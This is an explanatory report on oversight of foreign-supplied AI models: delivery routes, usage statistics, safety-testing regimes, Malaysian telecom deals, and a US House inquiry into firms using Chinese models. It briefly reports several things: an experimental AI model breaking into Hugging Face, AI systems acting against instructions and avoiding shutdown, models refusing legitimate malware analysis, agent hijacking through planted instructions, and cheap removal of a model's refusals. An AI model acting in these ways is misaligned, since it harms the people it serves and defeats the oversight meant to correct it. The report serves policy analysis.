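# Oversight of AI models and infrastructure supplied across borders by developers outside the main safety-evaluation regimes

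## How a foreign AI model reaches a company, and who is expected to check it

Oversight of foreign-supplied AI covers the tests, promises and legal duties that apply to an AI system whose developer and user are in different countries. It drew wide attention after January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that upset stock markets by challenging American rivals at lower cost, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* recounts. Companies in many countries have since built products on Chinese models. Most Chinese developers take little part in the best-known arrangements for testing advanced AI, which grew up around a few American laboratories and the governments in Washington, London and Brussels.

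The provider is the company that develops a model or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the company or public body that uses the model in its own operations or services. Other firms often stand between them, such as a cloud company that runs the model, a reseller, or a specialist that retrains it. One firm can hold both roles. For example, a company that adapts a Chinese model and sells the result is the deployer of the original model and the provider of the adapted one.

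### Four routes across a border

Which checks can work depends heavily on how the model arrives.

| Route | Who sees the data | Who can update or withdraw the model | Who can monitor its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app or API | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Open weights on a third-party cloud | The host | The host, for the copy it runs | The host; the provider only if a contract allows it |
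| Self-hosted weights, often modified | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |
| A full AI stack bought with chips and cloud | The data centre's operator, and the supplier where it has access | Operator and supplier, layer by layer | The operator, and the supplier where it runs the service |

An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the provider's servers and receives answers. Because the model never leaves those servers, the provider can restrict its use and change its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests) as new risks appear. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) makes this point about proprietary models generally. This control also means that customers can lose access suddenly, and the risk is not limited to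 Chinese suppliers. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 on national security grounds. Customers also cannot easily tell which company's model is answering their requests. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, of routing some of their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude models. If this allegation by a competitor is right, those users' data went to a company they had not chosen.

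Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and then run or modify the model. Many customers have a hosting company run it for them. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* describes start-ups that pay firms such as Featherless and OpenRouter to use Chinese models while keeping user data in the United States. The data then goes to the host instead of the Chinese provider. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* counts more than 40 hosts for a single DeepSeek model on OpenRouter. Each host could apply its own filters and keep its own logs, or do neither.

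A provider can negotiate for access to data even when another company hosts its model. Moonshot has held early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its Kimi K3 model for a share of the revenue, and Nolan lists data access and the auditing of token usage among the unsettled points. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word.) When the provider is also the host, as when Alibaba's cloud serves Alibaba's Qwen models, it has the same access to data as it would through an ordinary API, even if the weights are open. A deployer can easily move between running a model itself and using the provider's cloud. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up that builds virtual worlds, tests Qwen models on its own servers and may move them to Alibaba Cloud once its product is public, its chief executive told The Wire China.

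Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on machines the deployer controls. The provider receives no prompts and cannot recall or repair the copy, while the deployer can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Companies can have good reasons for wanting this control. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the American platform where most developers publish open weights. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face's staff finished the job on their own infrastructure with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into an in-house system, which it now uses for document review that previously ran on Claude. Its technology chief argued that specialising an open model costs less than buying ever-larger ones.

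A company that hosts a model itself often downloads a file that the model's developer didn't publish. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running compressed models on modest hardware. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them. Provenance, the record of which base model a product came from and how people changed it, therefore depends on labels written by strangers. The company can keep the copy it has, but it has no guarantee of being able to download the next version. The Wire China notes that Alibaba's latest Qwen models are closed and available only by subscription.

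The AI stack consists of chips, data centre, cloud software, model and application. A government or telecom operator may buy most of these together, sometimes as a sovereign AI cloud, meaning infrastructure intended to keep a state's data and AI use under its own law and control. Using local data centres determines where the data is stored, but not who holds administrator rights, issues software updates or supplies replacement chips, and testing the model does not show this either. Chinese suppliers have the infrastructure for such sales in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent report 37 availability zones (separate clusters of data centres), against 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, though The Wire China cautions that not all of the Chinese services there can process AI workloads. American suppliers also sell stacks, and a buyer of Nvidia chips depends on Nvidia and US export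 policy in much the same way.

### How widely companies use these models

No public statistic covers all four routes. Download counts provide some evidence about open weights, marketplace data about hosted models, and spending surveys about what firms pay for. None of these sources includes purchases of full stacks.

The most widely circulated download figure needs correcting. The Wire China wrote that American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face had fallen from 60 percent four years ago to 16 percent now, and attributed the fall to cheap Chinese alternatives. Both numbers match results in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Hugging Face's complete download logs. The American share did exceed 60 percent before late 2022. But the later figure, 15.8 percent, covers August 2024 to August 2025, so it is a year or more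 out of date. It also counts only models created within that year, to exclude software that keeps fetching old models automatically. Chinese competition explains the figure poorly, because China's share on the same count was 17.1 percent, barely more than that of the United States. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8 percent and international or online groups 23.8 percent. The largest single account, with 16.4 percent, republishes other developers' models in convenient formats. The original models may well be Chinese or American, but the table does not attribute these downloads to their developers.

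The 16 percent figure describes one narrow slice, and other counts differ from it. A table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, apparently from the same research project, puts China at 44.2 percent and the United States at 27.9 percent for 2025. Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models 41 percent of the past year's downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models and leaves out the small search and classification models that dominate raw totals. It counts 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for China by March 2026 and 723 million for the United States, which makes the American share about 35 percent. China has a clear lead in open weights on all of these measures.

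Download totals can be reported inconsistently. For example, Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that they occurred within six months, whereas CCPIT (2026), in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, describes a cumulative total across all platforms, with about 2.045 billion from Hugging Face in 2026.

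Even a clean download count would not measure deployment. Lambert and Brand count every request to the file server, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds one. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, which removes same-day repeats but still counts the nightly test every time and the bank only once. Download counts also give little weight to the large models whose capabilities worry safety testers. According to The AI Wire, models above 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of all-time downloads, while those with fewer than a billion account for 83 percent.

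Marketplace data is a closer measure of use. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many models through one connection. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models took about 48 percent of requests on the platform in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, compared with 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. In the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg data that put the Chinese share among companies in the United States at roughly 60 percent in July. A Friedrich Naumann Foundation study, summarised in Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland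 und Europa*, put the Chinese share across the EU at 58 percent in July and August, up from about 15 percent a year earlier.

These shares describe only OpenRouter's customers. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure because its user base is limited and its figures lean towards models that have no API elsewhere. Usage under a company's direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in the data. Late in 2025 OpenRouter handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, against about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone, according to a16z's *State of AI*, a study of the platform's own data. OpenRouter has grown enormously since, but its data still has the same selection bias.

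Spending data points to a much smaller shift. Ramp, an American company that handles corporate spending, found that 6.1 percent of its AI-buying customers paid for model-serving platforms in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's was 39.7 percent. As Nolan explains, the serving platforms offer open models in general, so the Chinese share must be smaller still. Spending probably understates use, since Mozilla estimates that open models account for a third of real-world AI usage but 4 percent of revenue. The best evidence on deployment is a May 2026 developer survey by SlashData and Mozilla, which found that 51 percent of developers who use open models run them in production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. The survey's headline results do not separate Chinese models from the rest. Chinese models have become a normal choice for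 developers, but nobody has established how many are running in live services, or which ones.

### Who is expected to check

Three kinds of oversight could apply to any of these models. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks, and for weak safeguards before anyone releases or uses it. Testers can do the same work after release, in a post-release evaluation, but if the weights are open, the findings come too late to change the copies already in circulation. A safety commitment is a developer's voluntary public promise about testing, disclosure, or the thresholds at which it would hold a model back. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. Someone has to notice the harm first, and when the deployer hosts the weights itself, only the deployer or its customers can do so.

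All three tend to focus on the model itself. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The deployer usually sets these, and so has to do much of the checking whatever the provider has done.

There are four main regimes. First, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models by voluntary agreement with developers, in some cases before release. Second, leading laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they test for and the protections each capability would require. Third, the EU AI Act imposes duties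 on providers of general-purpose AI models (those able to perform many different tasks), wherever the providers are based. Fourth, California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

A developer can be partly outside these regimes. Most of the concern is about six Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, the internet group Tencent, and Huawei, which sells chips and cloud services as well as models. None has announced an agreement on pre-release testing with CAISI or UK AISI, although CAISI has tested some Chinese models after release. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024. The EU's law covers any of the six that places a general-purpose model on the European market. A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests, for itself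 or for Chinese regulators.

Developers in other countries span the same range. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both in the United Arab Emirates, signed the Seoul commitments, as did South Korea's Naver and Samsung. India's Sarvam AI and Russia's Sber and Yandex did not. South Korea has since backed national champions that, according to Hugging Face, include Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, so South Korean developers are likely to become more common as foreign suppliers.

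Western firms can also fall outside the main safety-evaluation regimes. Meta declined in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though the law still applies to it. There is a less visible gap in the oversight of companies that build on another developer's weights. Voluntary government testing concentrates on the laboratories that train frontier models from scratch, but The AI Wire reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters now have a Chinese base. Harvey, an American legal technology firm, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and says that Tenet beats K3 and leading American systems on complex legal work. A safety test of K3 as Moonshot released it would not show how Tenet behaves after that extra training.

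## Telecom operators in Malaysia: Huawei and the state AI cloud, and U Mobile's two partners

Telecom operators are unusual customers for foreign AI because they run it in their own networks and also resell it to other businesses. Two Malaysian cases are fairly well documented. The government is planning a state AI cloud and has reportedly considered Huawei chips for it. U Mobile, the country's third-largest mobile operator, signed with OpenAI in August 2026 and with Tencent Cloud a month later.

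### The state AI cloud

In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026, and that DeepSeek would make a model available. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day and gave no reason. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

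The current project dates from October 2025, when Anwar Ibrahim, the prime minister and finance minister, announced a sovereign AI cloud in his 2026 budget speech. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the telecoms regulator, would develop it with an investment of RM2 billion (a little under $500 million). *MCMC to build RM2 billion 'sovereign AI cloud'* (Sinar Daily, 2025) gives the aims as data sovereignty and stronger national AI capabilities. *Budget 2026* (Chee, 2025) lists the cloud among several measures meant to make Malaysia an "AI nation" by 2030.

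Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* names state-linked Telekom Malaysia (TM) as the project's manager. TM was a natural candidate, since it claims in slides on a government website to be the only local large-scale cloud company on the government's MyDIGITAL panel (TM, 2026). Much of what TM already sells is American, including Microsoft's Azure and Broadcom's VMware. It also rents out Nvidia processors in its Malaysian data centres, a service it markets as sovereign, according to TechNode Global. In July 2026, MCMC and the National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum of understanding with the American company IBM (2026) on sovereign AI and quantum computing.

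On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for its state AI cloud, in a story carried by The Business Times as *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Its sources, who were not authorised to speak publicly, did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. One said that the government regarded the choice as purely commercial. The prime minister's office, the digital ministry and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment. The next day, Wang (2026) wrote in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia had announced no decision on a supplier. The purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI processors over American ones.

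The 910C is one of the chips the US government named in its 2025 warning. The US argues that Huawei probably obtained these chips in breach of US export rules, because their design or manufacture relied on American technology, and that anyone who knowingly uses them may commit a further breach. *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (Stan, 2026) points out that this amounts to regulating a sale between two other countries, and that no government has yet tested the claim by openly refusing to comply. Refusing would be risky for Malaysia because TM's existing AI service depends on Nvidia chips, whose export the same US authorities control.

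On 18 November 2026 Anwar and President Trump announced that they intended to cooperate on the cloud, with $50 million of American support (about a tenth of the planned budget) and possible participation by US technology firms. According to Astro Awani's *Malaysia, AS berhasrat jalin kerjasama sokong pembangunan Awan AI Berdaulat Malaysia*, the money would come through a programme called SI SPARK, and the two governments must still agree on the terms and scope. The money could pay for technical assistance and training for Malaysian staff, among other things.

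Neither government has described the offer as a decision to use American chips. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* cites an MCMC statement that Malaysia keeps the right to decide the cloud's design, procurement and operating arrangements. TM's exact role could therefore still change. No chip supplier had been announced by early December, and it is not public whether the American offer ended the discussions about Huawei.

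In the latest firm decision, TM confirmed on 30 November that its subsidiary will own and operate SALAM for 25 years. The 5,582-kilometre submarine network will link Peninsular Malaysia with Sabah and Sarawak. Lowyat.NET, a Malaysian technology site, reports in *TM To Own And Operate SALAM Submarine Cable Network For 25 Years* that TM will reserve four fibre pairs for national needs, including sovereign cloud infrastructure.

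### What the checks on the cloud examine

The public record contains five checks on this project, some of which are still only conditions for a later agreement.

| Check | Who applies it | When | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The Malaysian government | Before it signs with a supplier | Compliance with procurement rules and with technical and security requirements |
| Export control | The US Commerce Department | Before purchase and during use | The origin of the chips, and their use |
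| Data location | MCMC | In the design and during operation | Whether equipment and data stay in Malaysia |
| Foreign access to data | MCMC, through its choice of operator and contracts | In the design and during operation | Who holds the data and which law governs it |
| Conditions on the $50 million | Both governments | Before the support begins | The scope and terms of the assistance |

The concern about foreign access has a legal basis in the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored abroad. MCMC used almost the same words in November, when it said that the cloud's infrastructure and data would remain in Malaysia's possession, custody and control. This looks like an answer to the CLOUD Act, although the news reports of the statement do not name the law. Chinese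 suppliers raise a similar problem, because China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work.

Keeping the servers in Malaysia does not solve either problem, because a supplier with administrator rights may have enough control over the data for a foreign authority to make demands of that supplier. The exposure is much smaller if TM runs everything itself and the supplier has no access. This depends largely on the operating contracts, and Malaysia has not published any. MCMC is also developing the cloud while regulating the telecoms company expected to run it, which raises a question about its independence.

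As far as the published terms show, none of the five checks covers the behaviour of the models the cloud will run. No official has publicly named a model for the cloud since the withdrawn speech of May 2025. The "technical and security requirements" in the November statement could include model testing, but MCMC has not said what they are. It may be too early to expect a test, because nobody has built the cloud yet. Public argument has been about chips and data for more than a year. Even if every record stays inside Malaysia, a model could still give a civil servant dangerous advice or write insecure code for a ministry.

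A safety test of the model would be just as necessary on American chips as on Huawei's. Nvidia processors run Qwen and DeepSeek models as readily as American ones, and TM's customers could load Chinese open-weight models onto its Nvidia service today. Huawei's Ascend chips would narrow the choice of models somewhat, since they need models adapted to Huawei's software.

### Malaysia's AI bill

Malaysia has no general AI law yet. In February 2026 Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament that he expected to introduce an AI Governance Bill that year. According to Malay Mail's *Digital minister confirms AI governance bill to combat deepfakes* (2026), the bill would define the responsibilities of those who develop or deploy AI systems, require technology providers to manage risks in advance, and create a mechanism for reporting incidents. By October the expected introduction had slipped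 to early 2027, and the ministry was still drafting the bill at the end of that month.

The planned AI bill, which is relevant to both operators, would cover AI systems throughout their life cycle, as well as their developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. El Balad's *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجلس النواب*, which relays the national news agency Bernama, reports the minister as saying that the law would apply across all sectors and set obligations by the harm a system could cause as well as the industry that uses it. Under that approach, an AI agent that can change settings on a mobile network might face heavier duties than a chatbot at the same company. It is unclear who would do the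 testing, and whether a company that only resells someone else's model would count as a developer, a deployer or neither.

In July 2026 the government launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state company that coordinates AI policy, and announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute. The institute's tasks include safety assessments, testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. In early October the minister spoke of the institute as already established, but seven weeks later, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), he said the government was still developing it. There is no public sign that the institute has tested a model for either operator.

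The ministry is also working on technical projects, including an AI code of ethics, a standards platform and a project called MY-AISafe. The minister describes them in Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* as guidance and safety testing to support the bill. In the same speech he cited Anthropic's reports of AI systems acting against instructions and avoiding shutdown, so the government is aware of risks that come from the model itself. A regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, will have its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) describes its work as capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, and does not mention testing particular models.

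Until the bill passes, Malaysia relies on existing laws. Lowyat.NET's *Govt To Adopt "Two-Pronged" Approach With AI Governance Bill* reports that the minister also spoke in June of assessing products before deployment, but gave no procedure. Malaysia has already acted once over a foreign model's behaviour. Law (2026) recounts in *Gobind* that the government suspended Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, early in 2026 after users found it would produce sexually explicit images of women and children. The suspension came after the harm, and it worked on a service that Malaysians reached over the internet. A similar suspension would not stop a model that a company runs on its own machines.

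### U Mobile's agreements with OpenAI and Tencent Cloud

U Mobile has almost 10 million customers and about a fifth of the Malaysian mobile market. Under its agreement with OpenAI, it plans to use AI in customer service, software development, data analysis, network operations and cybersecurity. TelecomTV's *U Mobile turns to OpenAI for AI-native telco smarts* reports that U Mobile will get early access to OpenAI's latest frontier models, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides cloud infrastructure and technical help. OpenAI also becomes an "anchor partner" of U Mobile's Enterprise Innovation Platform, where businesses, start-ups and universities develop applications.

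The agreement with Tencent Cloud, announced on 15 September 2026, is narrower. It is a memorandum of understanding to explore 5G and AI products for businesses on the same platform. According to Tanner, in *Tencent Cloud partners with U Mobile on enterprise 5G and AI solutions*, the partners will hold workshops, demonstrations and pilot projects and share technical expertise, including on security. Tencent Cloud calls it its first official AI-focused partnership with a Malaysian telecoms provider. The published description mentions no role for Tencent's models in U Mobile's own network or customer service.

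The two announcements give about equally little detail on oversight. Both invite businesses to "co-create, test and validate" applications, which in context means finding out whether a product works for a customer. Neither mentions testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. U Mobile and OpenAI promise to support "responsible and secure adoption of AI", without saying what that involves. Neither partner has publicly committed to telling U Mobile, its customers or a Malaysian authority when a model causes harm. Private contracts may contain such terms, and a contract with a cloud supplier would normally cover at least security breaches.

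The two suppliers differ in their relation to the main testing arrangements, which are separate from these agreements. Those arrangements grew up around laboratories including OpenAI, so U Mobile benefits from checks it did not have to negotiate. Tencent is largely outside them, so a cautious operator would have to ask for the company's own test results, or commission a test, to reach the same starting point.

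This advantage has limits. A pre-release test of an OpenAI model cannot show what happens when U Mobile connects it to a billing system or lets it respond to network faults. Early access could also reduce the time for outside scrutiny if U Mobile receives models before the public does, although the company has not said how early its access is. The OpenAI agreement also covers much more of U Mobile's business than the memorandum with Tencent. U Mobile therefore probably has more checking of its own to do under the OpenAI agreement, even though it starts with better information about the model.

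### How a supplier advises operators to choose

Operators do receive advice on choosing an AI partner, some of it from the companies that want the contract. In December 2026 Tencent Cloud's private-cloud business and Omdia, a research and consulting firm, published a white paper on how telecom operators can become cloud and AI providers. It is a vendor document. The press release from Tencent Cloud (2026) lists six criteria on which Omdia recommends that operators evaluate partners:

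1. open and compatible AI hardware;
2. an open platform that does not tie the operator to particular software;
3. support for white-labelling, which lets the operator sell the service under its own brand;
4. smart operations and maintenance;
5. telecom-grade security and disaster recovery;
6. integration with the operator's billing and network management systems.

The criteria do not include model safety testing, incident reporting or provenance. The fifth criterion comes closest to safety testing, but a platform could recover from a power failure within two minutes, as Tencent says its own does, and still run a model that helps any user write malware.

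The criteria fit Tencent's product suspiciously well, so a buyer using them would tend to score Tencent highly. The same press release advertises the product as compatible with different processors, built for white-label sale, resilient, equipped with AI-assisted maintenance and able to connect to existing billing systems. Omdia describes its research as opinion, not fact. The advice may still be sound, since an operator does need a cloud that works with its billing system, but the list is a poor substitute for a safety review. An American cloud supplier writing its own criteria would have similar reasons to favour its strengths.

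Tencent gives the example of an unnamed Southeast Asian mobile operator that used the platform to host a system that identifies people by the veins in their palms. After what the release calls internal validation, a provincial government department adopted the system for attendance and identity checks, and schools and commercial buildings later adopted it too. Tencent does not say who did the validation, what error rates they found or whether anyone repeated it for schoolchildren.

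### Offers to Egypt and to operators in Thailand

Huawei's bid in Egypt resembles the Malaysian project on a smaller scale. The company offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months, using 2,008 Ascend chips. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,408 of them would be top-end 950-series chips for training AI models. The other 600, from the same series or the older 910B line, would go into two clusters that run finished models for users. Together, the chips would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival consortium of Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

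These details come from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources and on documents its reporter reviewed. Huawei declined to comment, and its bid may not lead to a sale. The reported terms cover the number of chips and the construction time, but not which models Egypt would run or who would test them. The order's small size offers little reassurance, because a few hundred top Nvidia processors would probably be enough to serve a large open-weight model to thousands of officials.

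China Telecom, a state-owned Chinese operator, is offering other operators AI models and agents as well as computing power. At a summit in Bangkok in late October 2026, it launched a regional cooperation initiative on stage with companies including Singtel, Japan's NTT and the Thai operators AIS and TRUE. China Telecom (2026) says that its TokenHub service includes more than 170 large models, and that the overseas edition of TeleAgent, its platform for AI agents, will launch first in the Asia-Pacific region.

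The signed agreements cover less than the launch suggests. The memorandum with TRUE focuses on satellite services in Thailand, and those with the Malaysian satellite company MEASAT and Extend Networks cover satellite services in Malaysia. Only the memorandum with AIS might involve AI, and China Telecom's press release doesn't state its subject. There is no evidence here that any of these operators has bought a Chinese model. But if one did resell TokenHub, it would be offering its customers models from many developers, and it would learn little about the other 169 from a safety test of one model.

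### Risks specific to operators

A telecom operator's records show who its customers are, whom they call, what they pay and roughly where they have been. A customer-service model may need some of this data to answer a simple question about a bill. U Mobile's customer data could pass through systems run by OpenAI and AWS, and the company has not said publicly which records it will share or whether processing will stay in Malaysia. A local model would avoid sending data abroad, but staff could still give it access to more records than it needs.

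Network control is more serious, because a mistake can cut off people who never chose to use AI. U Mobile wants "more intelligent network operations", which could mean anything from summarising fault reports to letting an agent change settings on its own. Attackers may also plant instructions in the fault reports or customer emails that an agent reads, which is known as agent hijacking. An agent that only drafts a recommendation for an engineer can do far less harm than one that can restart equipment.

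Operators also depend on each other. Malay Mail's *TM pivots to U Mobile for 5G services as it terminates DNB agreement* (2026) reports that TM signed a three-year contract in February 2026 to move its mobile customers onto U Mobile's 5G network. U Mobile in turn leases fibre lines and data-centre space from TM under a ten-year agreement worth RM2.4 billion. An AI-caused fault at U Mobile could therefore affect TM's customers, although TM has no public role in checking U Mobile's models. Infrastructure is also becoming more concentrated in TM, which is expected to run the state cloud and will own a cable that carries part of the cloud's traffic.

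A bank that adopts a weak model exposes its own customers, whereas an operator that resells the same model to businesses may pass it to thousands of firms, most of them too small to test it. Each firm becomes a deployer with its own data and uses, which the operator's test, if there was one, may not have covered. White-labelling also makes the original supplier harder to trace. One of the operators in Tencent's white paper now sells cloud services built on Tencent's platform under its own brand, so a customer looking for safety results might not know which supplier to check.

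## Companies that build on Chinese models: Airbnb, Cursor, DoorDash and a Russian reseller

The US coding platform Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned only afterwards, in 2026, that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Two committees of the US House of Representatives then investigated Anysphere, the short-term rental platform Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash. Their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November 2026, gives unusually concrete figures for the use of Chinese models inside large companies.

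### How the committees investigated

Republicans Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, led the inquiry, which they opened on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and what they had discussed with the Chinese providers. The committees also asked the companies to provide details of data handling and security assessments by May, according to *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* (IANS).

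Moolenaar, one of the chairmen, said in April that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". In their 31 July letter to DoorDash, the committees also acknowledged that companies may choose such models for their capability, lower cost and easier customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The House Homeland Security Committee lists internal evaluation records, classified briefings and closed-door meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics among its sources. The committees also consulted American frontier developers, who know the technology well but compete with the Chinese companies. Outsiders cannot check the report's classified annex.

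### The five findings and their evidence

The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, says the committees cite a 41 percent share of downloads. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) says they also use OpenRouter data. Neither downloads nor OpenRouter data measures deployment well. The evidence from companies is better. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models without having paid a Chinese developer, so no sales record would reveal this use.

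Second, the committees attribute the adoption of Chinese models to their low cost, customisability and near-frontier performance. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese models. But the committees did not estimate the cost of self-hosting, where a company pays for computers and engineers instead of tokens, so the 30-fold gap may overstate what such a company saves.

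The third finding concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In a joint advisory of 8 September, three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The committees also cite a Forbes report, which they present as unconfirmed, that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. Distillation matters for safety as well as intellectual property because a developer can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards.

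Fourth, the committees argue that China distributes open weights to make other countries dependent. They point to a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", state funding for loss-making developers, and new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. This is good evidence of an industrial policy, but the dependence so far looks milder than with telecom equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

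The fifth finding makes two claims about risk. The first is that Chinese models are becoming more useful to attackers. The committees rely on assessments by NIST and an American developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits on its own. An estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This danger is serious, but it comes mainly from people who set out to misuse the model, and ordinary tests can measure it. The second claim is that the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This claim matters more to a company such as Airbnb and is much harder to prove.

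### What the three companies run, and what they check

| Company | Chinese models and uses | Route | Checks on the public record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models for customer support | Open weights on third-party clouds in the US | Approval of the hosting companies | Says it relies overwhelmingly on American models |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2 | Modified open weights; host not stated | No details | Will explore phasing out Chinese models |
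| DoorDash | 25 model families, with Kimi among the models it uses | Downloaded open weights; machines not specified | File checks, restrictions on outputs and actions, guardrails | Could replace most uses almost immediately |

Airbnb uses one Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls each day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American service providers that keep data and operations separate (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). This is compatible with these daily volumes, since Airbnb did not say how much AI work it does in total.

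The approval that Airbnb mentions applies to the hosting providers. It helps determine where customer data goes, but does not show the public how the model behaves. For example, a poor summary of a guest's complaint about a hidden camera could do harm even if the complaint never left an American server. Airbnb may well have tested for such errors. The committees asked it for security assessments, but the public accounts of its evidence do not describe any tests before use.

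DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The 25 model families it reported are those it had authorised and deployed at a computing and serving cost of at least $5,000 each. A small internal tool could meet that threshold, so the count is a poor guide to how important each model is. DoorDash's co-founder has said that an internal system routes some tasks through Kimi.

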